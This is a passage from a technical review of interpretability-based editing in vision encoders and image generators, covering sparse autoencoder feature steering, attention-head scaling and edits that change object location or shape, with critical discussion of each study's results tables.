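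Another check is to pass the edited picture back through the encoder. Suppose a probe reads the square's centre as x = 112 in the edited activation but as x = 80, its original position, after re-encoding. Then the decoder failed to draw the square in its new position. Gu and colleagues re-encode their edited pictures and find that the edited feature doesn't always change in the intended direction.

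A picture that matches the edited activation when re-encoded may still contain invented detail that the encoder ignores. If the encoder doesn't record the number of windows, a picture with four windows and one with five can give the same activation. Checking with a different encoder helps. Allakhverdov and colleagues, for example, scored their reconstructions with CLIP as well as SigLIP2.

A researcher can also decode the same edited activation with a second decoder, which must accept activations from the same layers of the same encoder. *The Domain Is a Residue* comes close to this check. It trains a small network to make the features of simulated scenes resemble those of real ones, and repeats the training with each of four frozen decoders, using the same settings. The realism of the results depended on the decoder, but each run produced a different network and two of the decoders used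 other encoders, so the experiment tested the training method rather than a single fixed edit.

Two decoders with the same training data and losses may make the same mistakes. A pixel-loss decoder and a diffusion model are a better pair because the pixel-loss decoder tends to blur images, while the diffusion model tends to add detail that the activations don't contain. If the pixel-loss decoder produces a faint blob at the new position and the diffusion model produces a crisp heart there, both images support the change in location, but the diffusion model may have added the heart's outline.

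## Editing with sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns thousands of directions from activations without labels, and a researcher then looks for one that matches the desired change. Fitting a steering direction or choosing a donor image instead requires deciding which property to change first. The SAE edits in LeWorldModel failed, but that SAE was small and trained on a single simulated task. SAE edits have worked better in large pretrained encoders and image generators, mainly for colour and texture.

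### How an SAE learns its features

Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, trained SAEs on the patch tokens of CLIP and DINOv2. For a token h, the SAE computes a list of feature activations z and then rebuilds the token from them:

z = ReLU(V(h − b) + c)

ĥ = Wz + b

V and W are learned matrices, b and c are learned constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W is the direction of one feature, written w_k. The reconstruction ĥ is therefore a sum of directions, each multiplied by its activation z_k, plus a constant. Training minimises

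|h − ĥ|² + λ Σ z_k

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second penalises activations, so most end up at zero. The coefficient λ sets the balance between the two terms.

Gu and colleagues instead kept only the largest activations, about 32 per token on average, and set the rest to zero. Their SAE for patch tokens had 16,384 features, although each token has 1,024 numbers.

The features come without names, so researchers usually name one by looking at the images that activate it most. This can mislead. Stevens and colleagues found a CLIP feature that was active on Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana, but not on Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. The closest DINOv2 feature was also active on the Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet photographs that activated it most showed lamps.

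### Changing one feature

An SAE's reconstruction is never exact. If e is the error h − ĥ, the original token is h = Wz + b + e. To edit feature k, the researcher multiplies its activation by a number γ, which turns z into z′, and leaves the other activations alone. Adding the error back gives

h′ = Wz′ + b + e = h + W(z′ − z)

The lists z′ and z differ only in entry k, by (γ − 1)z_k, so

h′ = h + (γ − 1) z_k w_k

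The edit removes the feature when γ = 0, leaves the token unchanged when γ = 1, and doubles the feature when γ = 2. For example, if z_k is 4, setting γ = 0 subtracts 4w_k from the token and setting γ = 2 adds 4w_k to it.

Stevens et al. and Gu et al. both keep the original activation in this way. Passing on Wz′ + b instead would discard e, which could include fine texture or anything else the SAE failed to capture. The output would then change even at γ = 1, and those changes would look like side effects of the edit. But when e is kept and the SAE captures only part of a property, the rest stays in e, and setting γ to 0 doesn't remove it.

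The formula also makes moving an object difficult. The edit does nothing where z_k is zero, whatever the value of γ. Suppose a feature is active only on the four tokens that cover the white square. Multiplying its activation can strengthen or weaken the square's appearance there, but it can't move the square one column to the right, because the feature is inactive on the new tokens in that column. The researcher would have to choose the square's new location and add w_k to the tokens there.

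Stevens and colleagues tested how their edits changed the outputs of classifiers and segmentation models. Changing features for bird markings changed the predicted species. In segmentation, which labels every part of an image, they report suppressing "sand" or "grass" without changing the scene's other labels. A segmentation map shows where an edit changed the labels, but it wouldn't reveal a change in an object's colour or texture that left its label the same.

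### How many features steer CLIP

In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) measured how often changing a single feature has a focused effect. They set one feature to a high value on every patch and compared CLIP's output with a vocabulary of about 5,000 words to get a probability for each word. Their steerability score squares the changes in these probabilities. A feature that moves all the probability to one word scores about 1, and one that spreads it evenly over n words scores about 1/n.

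A feature counted as steerable if it scored above 0.10, which corresponds to about ten words or fewer. In layer 11, 1,322 of the 12,000 features tested (11%) were steerable, and about 100 were "perfectly" steerable. Across CLIP's deeper layers, the steerable share was typically 10% to 15%.

A similar fraction of the network's own neurons were steerable, but an SAE has many more features than the layer has neurons. When Joseph and colleagues tested a quarter of each in layer 11, the features gave access to about 550 words and the neurons to about 50. Much of the SAE's advantage therefore comes from having more directions to choose from.

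An edit can score highly even if it changes more than the intended property. One of the strongest features moved CLIP's output towards "dragon". At full strength, a perfectly steerable feature leaves no probability for anything else in the image, so the score is highest when the original content has disappeared from the output. The score also doesn't measure whether the promoted words are related. Joseph and colleagues point out that a feature promoting "carrot" and "organization" equally would count as highly specific.

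Many of the other features either had almost no effect or spread probability over hundreds of words. Joseph and colleagues suggest that such features may not affect CLIP's output, may work only together with others, or may represent something the vocabulary has no word for.

Their suppression tests are closer to single-property editing. For example, suppressing features for blond hair improved CLIP's gender classification on photographs of faces, where hair color and gender are correlated. Across three tasks of this kind, edits in the middle layers worked best. But the tests again measured classification accuracy, so they don't show what else a picture would have lost.

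### Drawing the effect of a patch feature

Gu and colleagues' method, RecSAEI, turns SAE edits into images by decoding the edited patch tokens with an RAE. They applied it to DINOv3 and SigLIP 2.

For each feature, the method ranks the image's patches by activation and edits the smallest set that accounts for at least 80% of the feature's total activation, with a minimum of four patches. It applies the edit just before the encoder's last block, runs that block normally, and decodes the result. Comparing the decoded images for different values of γ shows what the feature changes.

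In one example, the images that most strongly activated a feature showed birds with pale tails, but many of the birds were also flying with their tails prominent. Increasing the feature turned the tail bright white, which suggests that the feature represents tail colour.

To test whether such pictures help in general, they asked GPT-5.6-Terra, a model that can compare images, to predict which of two photographs would activate a feature more. The photographs in each pair were similar overall but differed strongly in that feature. They tested 1,000 features per combination of dataset and encoder, with five pairs for each feature. The datasets were NABirds and CUB (both of birds), Cars, and ImageNet, which covers many kinds of object. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

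The table gives accuracy (%) for each kind of evidence about the feature. "Most active" and "least active" refer to photographs in which the feature has high and low activation, and "edited" refers to decoded pictures with the feature reduced and increased.

| Dataset and encoder | Text description | Most active | Most active, edited | Most and least active | Most and least active, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
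| NABirds, DINOv3 | 62.8 | 66.3 | 68.2 | 73.0 | 74.8 |
| NABirds, SigLIP 2 | 59.8 | 61.0 | 63.8 | 67.9 | 69.2 |
| CUB, DINOv3 | 59.0 | 64.3 | 65.4 | 70.3 | 71.4 |
| CUB, SigLIP 2 | 59.1 | 63.1 | 64.8 | 69.7 | 71.1 |
| Cars, DINOv3 | 61.5 | 67.4 | 68.4 | 73.2 | 74.3 |
| Cars, SigLIP 2 | 61.4 | 65.5 | 66.0 | 69.4 | 71.0 |
| ImageNet, DINOv3 | 74.1 | 74.7 | 71.4 | 76.9 | 76.2 |
| ImageNet, SigLIP 2 | 71.1 | 71.8 | 72.3 | 73.5 | 73.9 |

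Adding edited pictures to both kinds of photograph improved accuracy in seven of the eight cases, by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points. In the eighth, DINOv3 on ImageNet, accuracy fell from 76.9% to 76.2%. Adding edited pictures to only the most active photographs lowered it more, from 74.7% to 71.4%. With 5,000 pairs, a 3.3-point drop is unlikely to be chance, so the edited pictures were misleading for these features.

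Gu and colleagues note that ImageNet's categories are coarser, which makes the right photograph easier to pick without help. That could explain a small gain, but not a loss. The SAE for this case also had the largest reconstruction error of the four DINOv3 patch SAEs, so its features may have been less clean.

Ordinary photographs with low activation helped more than the edited pictures did, raising accuracy by 6.7 points on NABirds with DINOv3. The edited pictures therefore added some information about what a feature represents, but less than a simple contrast between real images did.

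### From a CLS feature to patch features

Because an RAE ignores the CLS token, Gu and colleagues change a CLS feature through the patch tokens. They train a second SAE, with 4,096 features, on DINOv3's final CLS tokens. For a chosen CLS feature with activation y, the method has four steps:

1. For each patch token p, compute the gradient g_p, which is the direction that raises y fastest. Keep the smallest set of patches that contains at least 80% of the total gradient length.
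2. For each patch feature k, compute q = g_p · w_k, the rate at which y changes when the token moves along w_k.
3. Score each patch feature by adding up |z_k q| over the chosen patches, and keep the K features with the highest scores.
4. At each patch, add up the directions of those K features, each multiplied by its q. Scale the result and add it to the token.

A strength s sets the total size of the change relative to the image's patch tokens. With s = 0.01, the norm of the change is 1% of the norm of all the patch tokens taken together.

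Multiplying by z_k in step 3 limits the choice to features already active in the image. When Gu and colleagues left out this multiplication and chose 128 features, 96% of them were inactive in the chosen patches. That version was less selective and stopped working at lower strengths.

The test compared RecSAEI with dense steering, which makes an edit of the same total size by adding the gradient itself to the same patches. It used 128 CLS features, with five NABirds images for each. Each edited picture was re-encoded to check whether the CLS feature had changed.

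| Strength | Direction | CLS feature change before decoding | CLS feature change after re-encoding | Mean squared pixel change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Dense gradient | 180.9 | 28.7 | 0.0046 |
| 0.01 | 256 patch features | 50.7 | 12.6 | 0.000039 |
| 0.03 | Dense gradient | 342.5 | −18.5 | 0.055 |
| 0.03 | 256 patch features | 99.8 | 33.9 | 0.00033 |

Dense gradient steering looks far stronger before decoding, but at a strength of 0.03 its images collapsed and the re-encoded CLS feature moved in the wrong direction. RecSAEI at 0.03 had a slightly larger effect than dense steering at 0.01, with about one fourteenth of the squared pixel change.

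The encoder's last block accounts for part of the difference. At a strength of 0.01, both methods started with changes of the same length, but after that block the dense change was more than nine times as long. The gradient probably picks up directions that the network is very sensitive to but that don't correspond to anything a picture normally contains.

Gu and colleagues also tried a difference of means between images with high and low activation of the CLS feature. It hardly changed the feature, although differences of means had worked better than probe weights in several earlier studies. They don't explain why, but it may be because the birds appear in different places and poses, so one average vector doesn't suit any particular patch.

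The selectivity score is the change in the target CLS feature divided by the average change in the other CLS features. RecSAEI was more selective than dense steering once it combined at least 32 patch features. But the average covers 4,095 features, so the score would barely drop even if a dozen of them changed as much as the target.

The re-encoded pictures also show how often each kind of edit worked as intended:

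| Edited feature | Correct direction | Steady increase with strength | Correlation with strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 64.4% | 63.1% | 0.71 |
| CLS | 87.0% | 73.9% | 0.93 |

More than a third of the edits to single patch features therefore failed the most basic test. Some of these edits may have left the feature unchanged rather than reversed the intended change, since both count as failures. The higher CLS figures don't prove that CLS features are cleaner, because RecSAEI used the gradient to tailor those edits to each image, while the patch edits multiplied one activation.

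### What changed in the pictures

Gu and colleagues mostly describe changes in colour, pattern and the shape of parts. One CLS feature turned a bird's brown neck grey with black spots. Another made a white stripe on a duck's face more prominent, and a third made car headlights taller and brighter. A patch feature added green herbs to a scene. The changes were consistent across the example images, and the overall scene stayed recognisable.

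Several of these edits changed more than one property. The neck changed in colour and pattern, and the headlights changed in height and brightness. The features may represent combinations of properties, such as a particular bird's plumage or a particular style of headlight.

The study describes no edit that moves an object. This is unsurprising, since RecSAEI edits only patches where a feature is already active or the gradient is large, and neither rule specifies a new position for the object. The study also doesn't measure position, so a small accidental shift could have gone unnoticed.

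### D-Scope: adding a feature inside a mask

In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) edited three diffusion transformers. SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt can generate an image in one step, and SANA is the slower model from which SANA-Sprint was derived. The researchers trained 150 SAEs with 18,432 features each and steered with the 30 from a middle layer.

The search for a "red dress" feature starts by collecting, for each feature, the 64 image patches that activate it most, each from a different image. SigLIP 2, which represents images and text in the same space, converts the patches to vectors, which are then averaged. The search picks the feature whose average vector best matches the text. Because searching for "red dress" often finds features for dresses in general, a second version, called contrastive search, first subtracts the vector for "dress". It produced larger target changes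 than the first version with every SAE and every generator.

The edit takes place inside an object mask. A segmentation model, SAM 3, outlines the dress in the unedited image, and every token p inside the outline receives the same vector:

h′ = h + M ρ R(t) u

M is 1 inside the mask and 0 outside it. The vector u is the feature's direction, scaled to length one. R(t) is the typical length of a token at denoising step t, so ρ = 0.3 adds a vector 30% as long as a typical token. Unlike RecSAEI's multiplication, this edit can introduce a feature that was inactive.

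The benchmark has 1,000 cases, covering 100 changes in ten contexts each. The changes are split equally among colour, material, texture or pattern, local appearance, and local state or geometry, such as opening an umbrella. Xu and colleagues measure the target change as the increase in SigLIP 2 similarity between the masked region and the requested text. They measure off-target change as the LPIPS perceptual distance outside the mask.

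Each feature is compared with two references. The dense reference adds a direction computed from the difference between the original image's activations and those of an image generated from the target prompt. The other generates an image from the target prompt. All values are multiplied by 1,000.

| Method | SANA-Sprint, target | SANA-Sprint, outside | Nitro, target | Nitro, outside | SANA, target | SANA, outside |
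|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single feature | 33.4 | 165.6 | 22.6 | 54.3 | 30.0 | 242.0 |
| Dense reference | 38.8 | 147.4 | 29.0 | 59.5 | 34.8 | 219.2 |
| Target prompt | 37.9 | 392.8 | 36.4 | 289.6 | 39.3 | 421.1 |

Without using a target image, the best features achieved 86%, 78% and 86% of the dense reference's target change for the three generators. The averages over all 15 SAEs for each generator were 79%, 69% and 82%. Colour and texture were easier to change than state or geometry.

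These are best-case results because, for each image, Xu and colleagues tried ten strengths and kept the one with the highest SigLIP 2 score. The same model had already chosen the feature, so errors in SigLIP 2 could affect the choice and also inflate the score. A random direction would probably also score above zero if they kept the best of ten attempts, but they didn't include one in their comparison.

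The outside score also doesn't fully measure unwanted changes to the dress itself. If an edit made the dress red but shortened it, the target score could still rise, and the outside score would reflect only part of the unwanted change. The benchmark doesn't include edits that move an object, and the method isn't suited to them because its mask stays on the object's original region.

Xu and colleagues also found that accurate reconstruction does not reliably indicate a useful dictionary. One SAE explained 99.97% of the variance in the activations but used only 1.5% of its features.

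### Do sparse features isolate single properties?

The training objective allows one feature to represent more than one property. Suppose two properties always occur together, and their directions u and v are perpendicular and have length one. Together they add u + v to the token. Two separate features would each need an activation of 1, for a total penalty of 2. A single feature pointing halfway between them reconstructs the same vector with an activation of √2, or about 1.41, so merging the properties lowers the penalty. Separate features become more useful if the training images also contain each property alone. As with difference of means, the variety of the images limits how well the method can separate properties.

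A property can also be spread over many features. Joseph and colleagues found 300 to 700 active features on a typical CLIP patch token, compared with 20 to 50 for GPT-2's text tokens. RecSAEI needed at least 32 patch features to beat dense steering on selectivity, and its effects levelled off only at about 128. An edit with that many features is a weighted sum of many directions, so its success is weak evidence that any one of them is selective.

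Gu and colleagues broke down three CLS features, and the same patch feature was the most influential in all three. It is more active on the background than on the object, and they interpret it as helping to indicate that an object is present elsewhere in the image. Editing this feature alone changed almost the whole picture.

Editing single features can also lower image quality. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) steered UnCLIP, which generates images from CLIP's image representation. Steering with ordinary SAE features tended to produce noisier images than steering with features from a variant that has a concept bottleneck, a layer whose units correspond to named concepts.

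Xu and colleagues' best evidence for selective features comes from a separate experiment without an object mask. They chose one feature for each of ten artistic styles and reversed its activation wherever it exceeded a threshold. With the best SAE for SANA-Sprint, a classifier no longer recognised the target style in 53.8% of images, against 3.5% when they edited a feature for a different style. It still recognised the other nine styles in 96.4% of cases. But suppression ranged from 100% for mosaic to 2.5% for neon lines, and they picked the best SAE using the same test results. Style also applies to a whole image, so the experiment doesn't show that a feature can change one object and leave its neighbours alone.

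For edits to single objects, the mask largely determines where the change appears by selecting which image tokens to edit. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, change a model's description from "a running dog" to "a running cat" by adding an SAE direction for the new animal only to selected image tokens.

That works only if an object's information is in the tokens that cover it. Kravets and colleagues checked whether the token that most activated an object's feature was inside the object's bounding box. With one small language model, it was inside the box in 92.7% of cases for DINOv2 but only 20.1% for CLIP. In CLIP, a mask drawn around a cat would therefore often miss the token where the "cat" feature is strongest.

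D-Scope's sparse edits and its dense reference used the same mask, so comparing them gives some idea of how much the SAE contributes beyond the mask. On SANA-Sprint and SANA, the best single features changed the surroundings slightly more than the dense direction did and achieved less of the target change. On Nitro, they changed the surroundings slightly less but also had a weaker effect on the target. The sparse features were easier to find because they needed no target image, but they weren't clearly better at preserving the rest of the image. Repeating the edits without the mask, and with random directions inside it, would show how much of the remaining precision comes from the features.

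## Changing shape and layout inside image generators

The sparse autoencoder edits mostly changed colour and texture and left objects where they were. To change an object's shape or position, researchers have instead scaled attention heads, edited the text that guides a generator, and added an object's features at chosen places in the image.

### Filling the notch of a dart

BEiT is a masked image model that predicts a code for each hidden patch, rather than the patch's pixels or average colour. A separate autoencoder has learned a fixed list of these codes (the codebook), each standing for a small piece of image. For each hidden patch, BEiT assigns every code a probability.

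Arnold and Gröbner (2026), in *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers*, tested whether BEiT would complete a partly hidden shape as a dart or a triangle. A dart is a four-sided shape with one corner pushed inwards, like an arrowhead with a notch at the back. They drew 10,000 black darts on white backgrounds, with random positions, orientations, sizes and angles, and hid the patches that covered the notch. Filling these patches with white would keep the dart, while filling them with black would close the notch and make a triangle. BEiT favoured the triangle, much as people tend to see convex shapes (shapes without dents) as objects.

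To find out which attention heads produce this preference, Arnold and Gröbner used the fact that the residual stream is a sum. A code's score is the dot product of its vector with the final token, so each head's output o adds its own share to the score. A head's push towards the triangle is

o·c(black) − o·c(white)

c(black) and c(white) are the codes that would fill the notch with black or white. If a head adds 0.5 to the black score and 0.3 to the white score, its net contribution towards the triangle is 0.2.

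The total stayed near zero until the last layer, where it moved towards the triangle by an amount that varied widely between darts. One head in the first layer, L0H9, shifted the total towards the triangle, while L9H6, in a later layer, shifted it towards the dart. L0H9's direct effect was too small to decide the outcome, but its output also feeds into every later layer.

Arnold and Gröbner tested this head by multiplying its output o by a number α. In the notation used for other edits, this adds the vector d = (α − 1)o, which differs from image to image. With α = 0.3, BEiT's predictions moved from the triangle side to the dart side, and the notch returned in the example reconstructions.

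### Other explanations for the restored notch

Arnold and Gröbner compared BEiT's predicted probabilities with those of an ideal triangle and an ideal dart, using Jensen-Shannon similarity, which is highest when two sets of probabilities agree. They chose this measure because it also detects changes in confidence that leave the reconstruction the same. We therefore can't tell from a shift in the score how often the shape changed, and they don't report how many of the 10,000 completions flipped.

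They also scaled several other heads, using factors from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.1, but show only the result for L0H9, so readers can't tell whether other heads moved the predictions just as far. With 41 settings for each head, the best result may also look stronger than a typical one.

Colour could also explain the scores, because "convex" always means black and "concave" always means white in these images. A head that favours black would get the same scores as one that favours convex shapes. L0H9 is in the first layer, so its attention can gather only the appearance and position of individual patches, which no earlier layer has combined into a shape. It may copy black from nearby patches into hidden ones. The preference for triangles could begin this way, but the copying would also affect hidden patches that have nothing to do with a notch.

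Two controls could separate these explanations. The first repeats the test with white darts on black. The second hides a patch in the middle of a solid black shape, where the correct answer is black regardless of how the model fills notches. If scaling L0H9 turned that patch white, the edit would have changed colour filling in general.

The intervention is good evidence that L0H9 affects how BEiT fills these notches. Arnold and Gröbner go further and write that it "proves" that the preference for convexity is an active force in the model. It doesn't prove that the head represents convexity, or that scaling the head changes shape alone. The study doesn't measure the effect on other properties or on other kinds of image, and Arnold and Gröbner acknowledge that they tested one architecture on synthetic shapes.

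### Square wheels that stay round

Shape edits can fail in full image generators even when the prompt specifies the new shape. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) studied FLUX.1[schnell], a diffusion transformer that generates an image from a text prompt in four denoising steps. Its first 19 blocks process text and image tokens in separate streams, which have their own weights and exchange information only through attention. The next 38 blocks process all the tokens together.

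Mazur and colleagues trained transcoders, which work like sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP's output from its input instead of rebuilding an activation from itself. They trained one transcoder for each stream in the first 16 blocks, each with 49,152 features. To edit a feature, they multiplied its activation by a number, and a negative number reversed its effect.

When prompted for a bicycle with square wheels, FLUX draws round ones. Mazur and colleagues found features for roundness in the text stream and features for angular shapes in both the text and image streams. They tried four edits on 16 prompts with five random starting points each, multiplying roundness features by −80, angularity features by 80, or combining the two. Only amplifying the angularity features in the image stream came close to producing square wheels, but it drew square outlines around wheels that stayed round.

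They argue that the text stream represents the request correctly but the information doesn't reach the image stream. But the edit to the image stream also failed to change the wheels, so a missing connection between the streams can't be the whole explanation. The features may represent angular outlines somewhere in the picture rather than the shape of a particular object.

### Moving an object with "left" and "right"

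Location edits in the same generator worked much better. Mazur and colleagues found two features in the eighth block's text stream, one active on the word "left" and the other on "right", whichever object the word describes. For a prompt such as "a red house on the left, a blue car on the right", they amplified the "right" feature and reversed the "left" one.

Three annotators judged each edit on 80 images, made from 16 prompts with five starting points each. They compared every edited image with the unedited one from the same starting point, without knowing which edit had been applied. The table gives the majority verdicts.

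| "Right" feature multiplied by | "Left" feature multiplied by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −10 | red object in the right half in 85% |
| not edited | −10 | red object in the right half in 39% |
| not edited | −30 | red object in the right half in 78% |
| −10 | 10 | layout unchanged in 97.5% |
| 3 | −3 | layout unchanged in 98.8% |
| 30 | −30 | 59 of 80 images degraded beyond recognition |
| 100 | −100 | 74 of 80 images degraded beyond recognition |

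As a control, the reversed pair pushes the red object towards the left, where it already is, and almost nothing changes. The move to the right therefore depends on the direction of the edit, not just on disturbing the two words.

During an edit, the transcoder replaces the original MLP, and Mazur and colleagues don't add its reconstruction error back, unlike Gu and colleagues with their sparse autoencoder. This replacement could have changed the layout by itself, but 78 of the 80 images kept their layout in the control with the reversed pair.

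The paired edit works only in a narrow range of strengths. It does almost nothing at 3, usually works at 10, and ruins most images at 30, and there are no results for strengths in between. The annotators judged only which half of the image contained the red object, so the experiment doesn't show whether the edit could move the object a chosen distance, as the white-square task requires.

The reported results cover only the red object's position, whether the layout changed, and whether the image was still recognisable. Mazur and colleagues give no figures for the red object's size, shape or colour, or for the blue object's position. Their example images suggest that the blue object sometimes moves too. In the house and car example, both objects were on the right after the paired edit at 10. Multiplying only the "left" feature by −30 mirrored the scene, so the car moved as well.

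A vision-language model also labelled the same images. It agreed with the annotators on 78% of the images in the location experiment, and the comparisons between edits came out the same way. But at a strength of 100, it labelled only 71.3% of images as degraded, compared with the annotators' 92.5%, so the boundary between a damaged image and an unrecognisable one is partly a matter of judgement.

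### Why the image stream has no "left" feature

Mazur and colleagues found no clearly interpretable spatial features in the image stream. This could mean that the text stream holds the instruction about location, and the image stream applies it without representing "left" as a separate property.

The image stream must still contain the object's location, because the final picture shows the house in a definite place. The location can be represented by which tokens contain house-like features. A transcoder applies the same dictionary at every grid position, so it doesn't need a feature for "house on the left". A "house" feature active on the left-hand tokens gives the same information. As with sparse autoencoder features, multiplying this feature wouldn't move the house.

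The search may also have missed some spatial features. Mazur and colleagues inspected about 2,000 of the roughly 1.6 million features in their dictionaries, and their transcoders cover only the MLPs in the first 16 blocks.

Another limitation is that their method for tracing connections between features treats the attention weights as fixed, so it shows which information moved from a word to an image token but not why that token attended to that word. If attention sends the "house" information to tokens on the left, then attention determines the house's location, and the method doesn't explain how.

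### From a word to a place in the image

In *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) studied that choice in much smaller models. They trained diffusion transformers from scratch on 10,000 drawings, each 128 by 128 pixels. Each drawing showed one red and one blue shape on a grey background, and the shapes were circles, squares or triangles. The captions gave the first shape's position relative to the second, as in "red square above and to the left of blue circle". They evaluated the models on eight relations: left, right, above, below and the four diagonals.

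The transformer processes each image as an 8 by 8 grid of tokens. Image tokens get information from the caption through cross-attention, in which they attend to the words instead of to each other.

One version represented each word as a fixed random vector plus a code for the word's position in the sentence. The random vectors had no built-in meaning, so the transformer had to learn everything about the relation words itself. It learned to handle them in two stages.

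In the first stage, attention head L2H8 compares image positions with the relation word. The attention score again has the form h(i)·M·h(j), but here i is an image token and j is a word. At the start, the image tokens contain only noise and their position embeddings. L2H8's learned M gives a high score when the position fits the word. For "above", the scores are highest at the top of the grid and fall smoothly towards the bottom. The score map for "below and right" is the sum of the maps for "below" and "right".

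Tokens that attend strongly to the relation word receive more of its value vector. This marks the region where the first object should go, and Wang and colleagues call the mark a positional tag.

In the second stage, tokens with the first object's tag attend to the first shape word through a later head, L4H3, and receive information about that shape. To test whether L4H3 uses the tag, Wang and colleagues added L2H8's output to plain position embeddings and gave the result to L4H3. The tagged positions attended to the word "square", which they didn't do without the tag.

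Removing L2H8's attention to the relation words lowered relation accuracy from 67% to 33%. Two objects placed at random would score roughly 30%, because "above" counted as correct if the first object was at least 8 pixels higher, however far it was to one side. Removing this one head therefore eliminated most of the model's control over layout. Removing L4H3's attention to the shape words lowered shape accuracy from 90% to 76%. Removing other heads had little effect in either test.

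Location and shape come from different words through different heads, so editing the tag could in principle move an object without changing what it is. Wang and colleagues removed the tag but didn't try replacing it with another location's tag during a full image generation.

### When one word carries both properties

The circuit changed when Wang and colleagues used T5, a pretrained language model, to encode the captions. T5's attention mixes information between words before the image generator receives them, so the vector for "circle" in "red square above blue circle" also contains information about the square, the colour blue and the relation "above".

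The generator used the relation information carried by the second shape word. Hiding the relation word from the generator had little effect, but hiding the second shape word lowered accuracy by 50% for shape, colour binding (giving each shape its own colour) and relation. Head L3H7 read the relation from the second shape word and produced the same kind of map over the grid as L2H8 had.

To edit the relation, Wang and colleagues first separated the second shape word's vector into parts:

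h ≈ v(second shape) + v(second colour) + v(first shape) + v(relation)

They estimated each part from captions with known labels, much as one regression can fit several properties at once. The relation accounted for about 12% of the variation in the word's vector. To change "lower left" to "lower right", they used

h′ = h − v(lower left) + 3v(lower right)

Wang and colleagues report that the objects moved to match the new relation and kept their shapes and colours, but they show example images without giving a success rate. They also don't explain the factor of 3 or compare it with other strengths. The edit changes the text input to the generator, so it would have to work through the same attention heads as an ordinary caption.

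An accidental edit, adding "the" before the second shape in a caption, provides much better measurements. The training captions never put "the" before a shape. Adding it changes T5's vector for the shape word that follows, and part of the change lies along the relation directions. The table compares captions like "red square is above blue circle" with captions like "red square is above the blue circle" for three text encoders. "CLIP" in the table means CLIP's text encoder. Each row covers 264 captions, with 50 images per caption.

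| Text encoder | Added word | Shape (%) | Colour (%) | Relation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | none | 87.7 | 92.8 | 84.3 |
| Random vectors | "the" | 90.0 | 94.2 | 86.2 |
| T5 | none | 85.7 | 89.2 | 80.8 |
| T5 | "the" | 91.5 | 93.1 | 49.8 |
| CLIP | none | 80.6 | 90.0 | 75.9 |
| CLIP | "the" | 83.2 | 92.5 | 78.2 |

With T5, the extra word changed the layout, while shape and colour accuracy rose slightly. Averaged over all eight relations, the first object ended up about 34 pixels to the left of the second, although the average offset should have been close to zero. A small change to one vector can therefore move objects without changing their basic shapes or colours, at least in this model. Because the layout is this sensitive, unrelated changes in wording can also move them.

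The automatic evaluation checked shape, colour, binding and relative position. It didn't compare the objects' sizes or rotations with those in an unedited image, and an edit could move both objects and still pass if their relative position was correct.

Like T5, CLIP mixes information between words, and its generator also relied mainly on the second shape word. But adding "the" didn't disrupt the CLIP generator, so mixing alone doesn't explain why T5's version was fragile. Removing the two relation heads in a smaller CLIP version also reduced shape, colour and binding accuracy somewhat, so those heads were less specialised than L2H8.

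It is unclear how far these circuits apply to large generators. Wang and colleagues also examined PixArt-Sigma, a pretrained diffusion transformer, but only 8 of 30 object pairs gave usable spatial results. For "A dog is on the left of a human", most of the spatial information came from the relation word, with some from the nouns. They identified three heads that seem relevant but don't report editing them.

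### Placing an object in one quarter of the image

Another way to control layout is to add an object's features at the desired location. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi, 2025) did this in Stable Diffusion v1.4, whose denoising network is a U-Net, not a diffusion transformer. A U-Net is a mainly convolutional network, with some attention layers, that shrinks the image's grid in stages and then enlarges it again. Skip connections carry information directly from the shrinking half to the enlarging half.

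They trained sparse autoencoders on the network's activations and labelled each feature with the objects that appeared where it was active. They then tried to confine an object, such as a bee, to one quarter of the image by editing an 8 by 8 grid of activations in the middle of the network:

- inside the chosen quarter: h′ = h + β Σ w_c
- outside it: h′ = h − Σ w_c

The sum covers all features labelled with the object, w_c is the direction of feature c, and β sets the edit's strength, scaled to the size of the sparse autoencoder's activations at each position. Like D-Scope's edit, this one can add features where they were inactive, so it can specify a new location for the object.

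The second line of the formula subtracts the same vector everywhere outside the chosen quarter, including places where the object was absent. Tinaz and colleagues describe this as setting the object's features to zero there, but that would require subtracting each feature's direction multiplied by its activation at that position. The program may do this correctly even though the formula doesn't.

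The experiment covered ten kinds of object in all four quarters of the image. A segmentation model, CLIPSeg, scored how well each pixel matched the object's name. An edit counted as successful if the centre of those scores fell in the chosen quarter. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

| Stage of denoising | Strength β | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Early (first 40%) | 4,000 | 80 |
| Middle (next 40%) | 400 | 35 |
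| Final (last 20%) | 1,000 | 23 |

The early edits clearly worked, but they were ten times as strong as the middle ones, which makes the stages harder to compare. Tinaz and colleagues don't report success rates for all three stages at the same strength. Stronger middle edits might have moved more objects, though even the weaker ones distorted the images. In one case, an edit meant to place a book in the top-left corner turned a teacup there into a book and left the original large book where it was.

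This example also shows a weakness of the score, which measures where the segmentation model detects the object, not whether the original object moved. A new book in the right corner could count as a success even if the old one had disappeared or the new one had a different size and cover.

For other properties, the evidence is limited to examples. Tinaz and colleagues say that objects they didn't target, such as a flower, remained in place after early edits. In the quadrant experiment, they didn't measure how much the rest of the scene changed.

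### When the layout becomes fixed

In all the diffusion studies, layout forms early in the generation process. Tinaz and colleagues could predict roughly where objects would appear from the activations at the first denoising step, when the model's estimate of the finished image still looked like a blur. The predicted regions overlapped the final objects with a score of about 0.26, where 1 is a perfect match. Prediction accuracy levelled off by the middle of the process.

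Early edits could still change the layout, even though it can be predicted at the first step. The starting noise and the prompt may only make one arrangement more likely.

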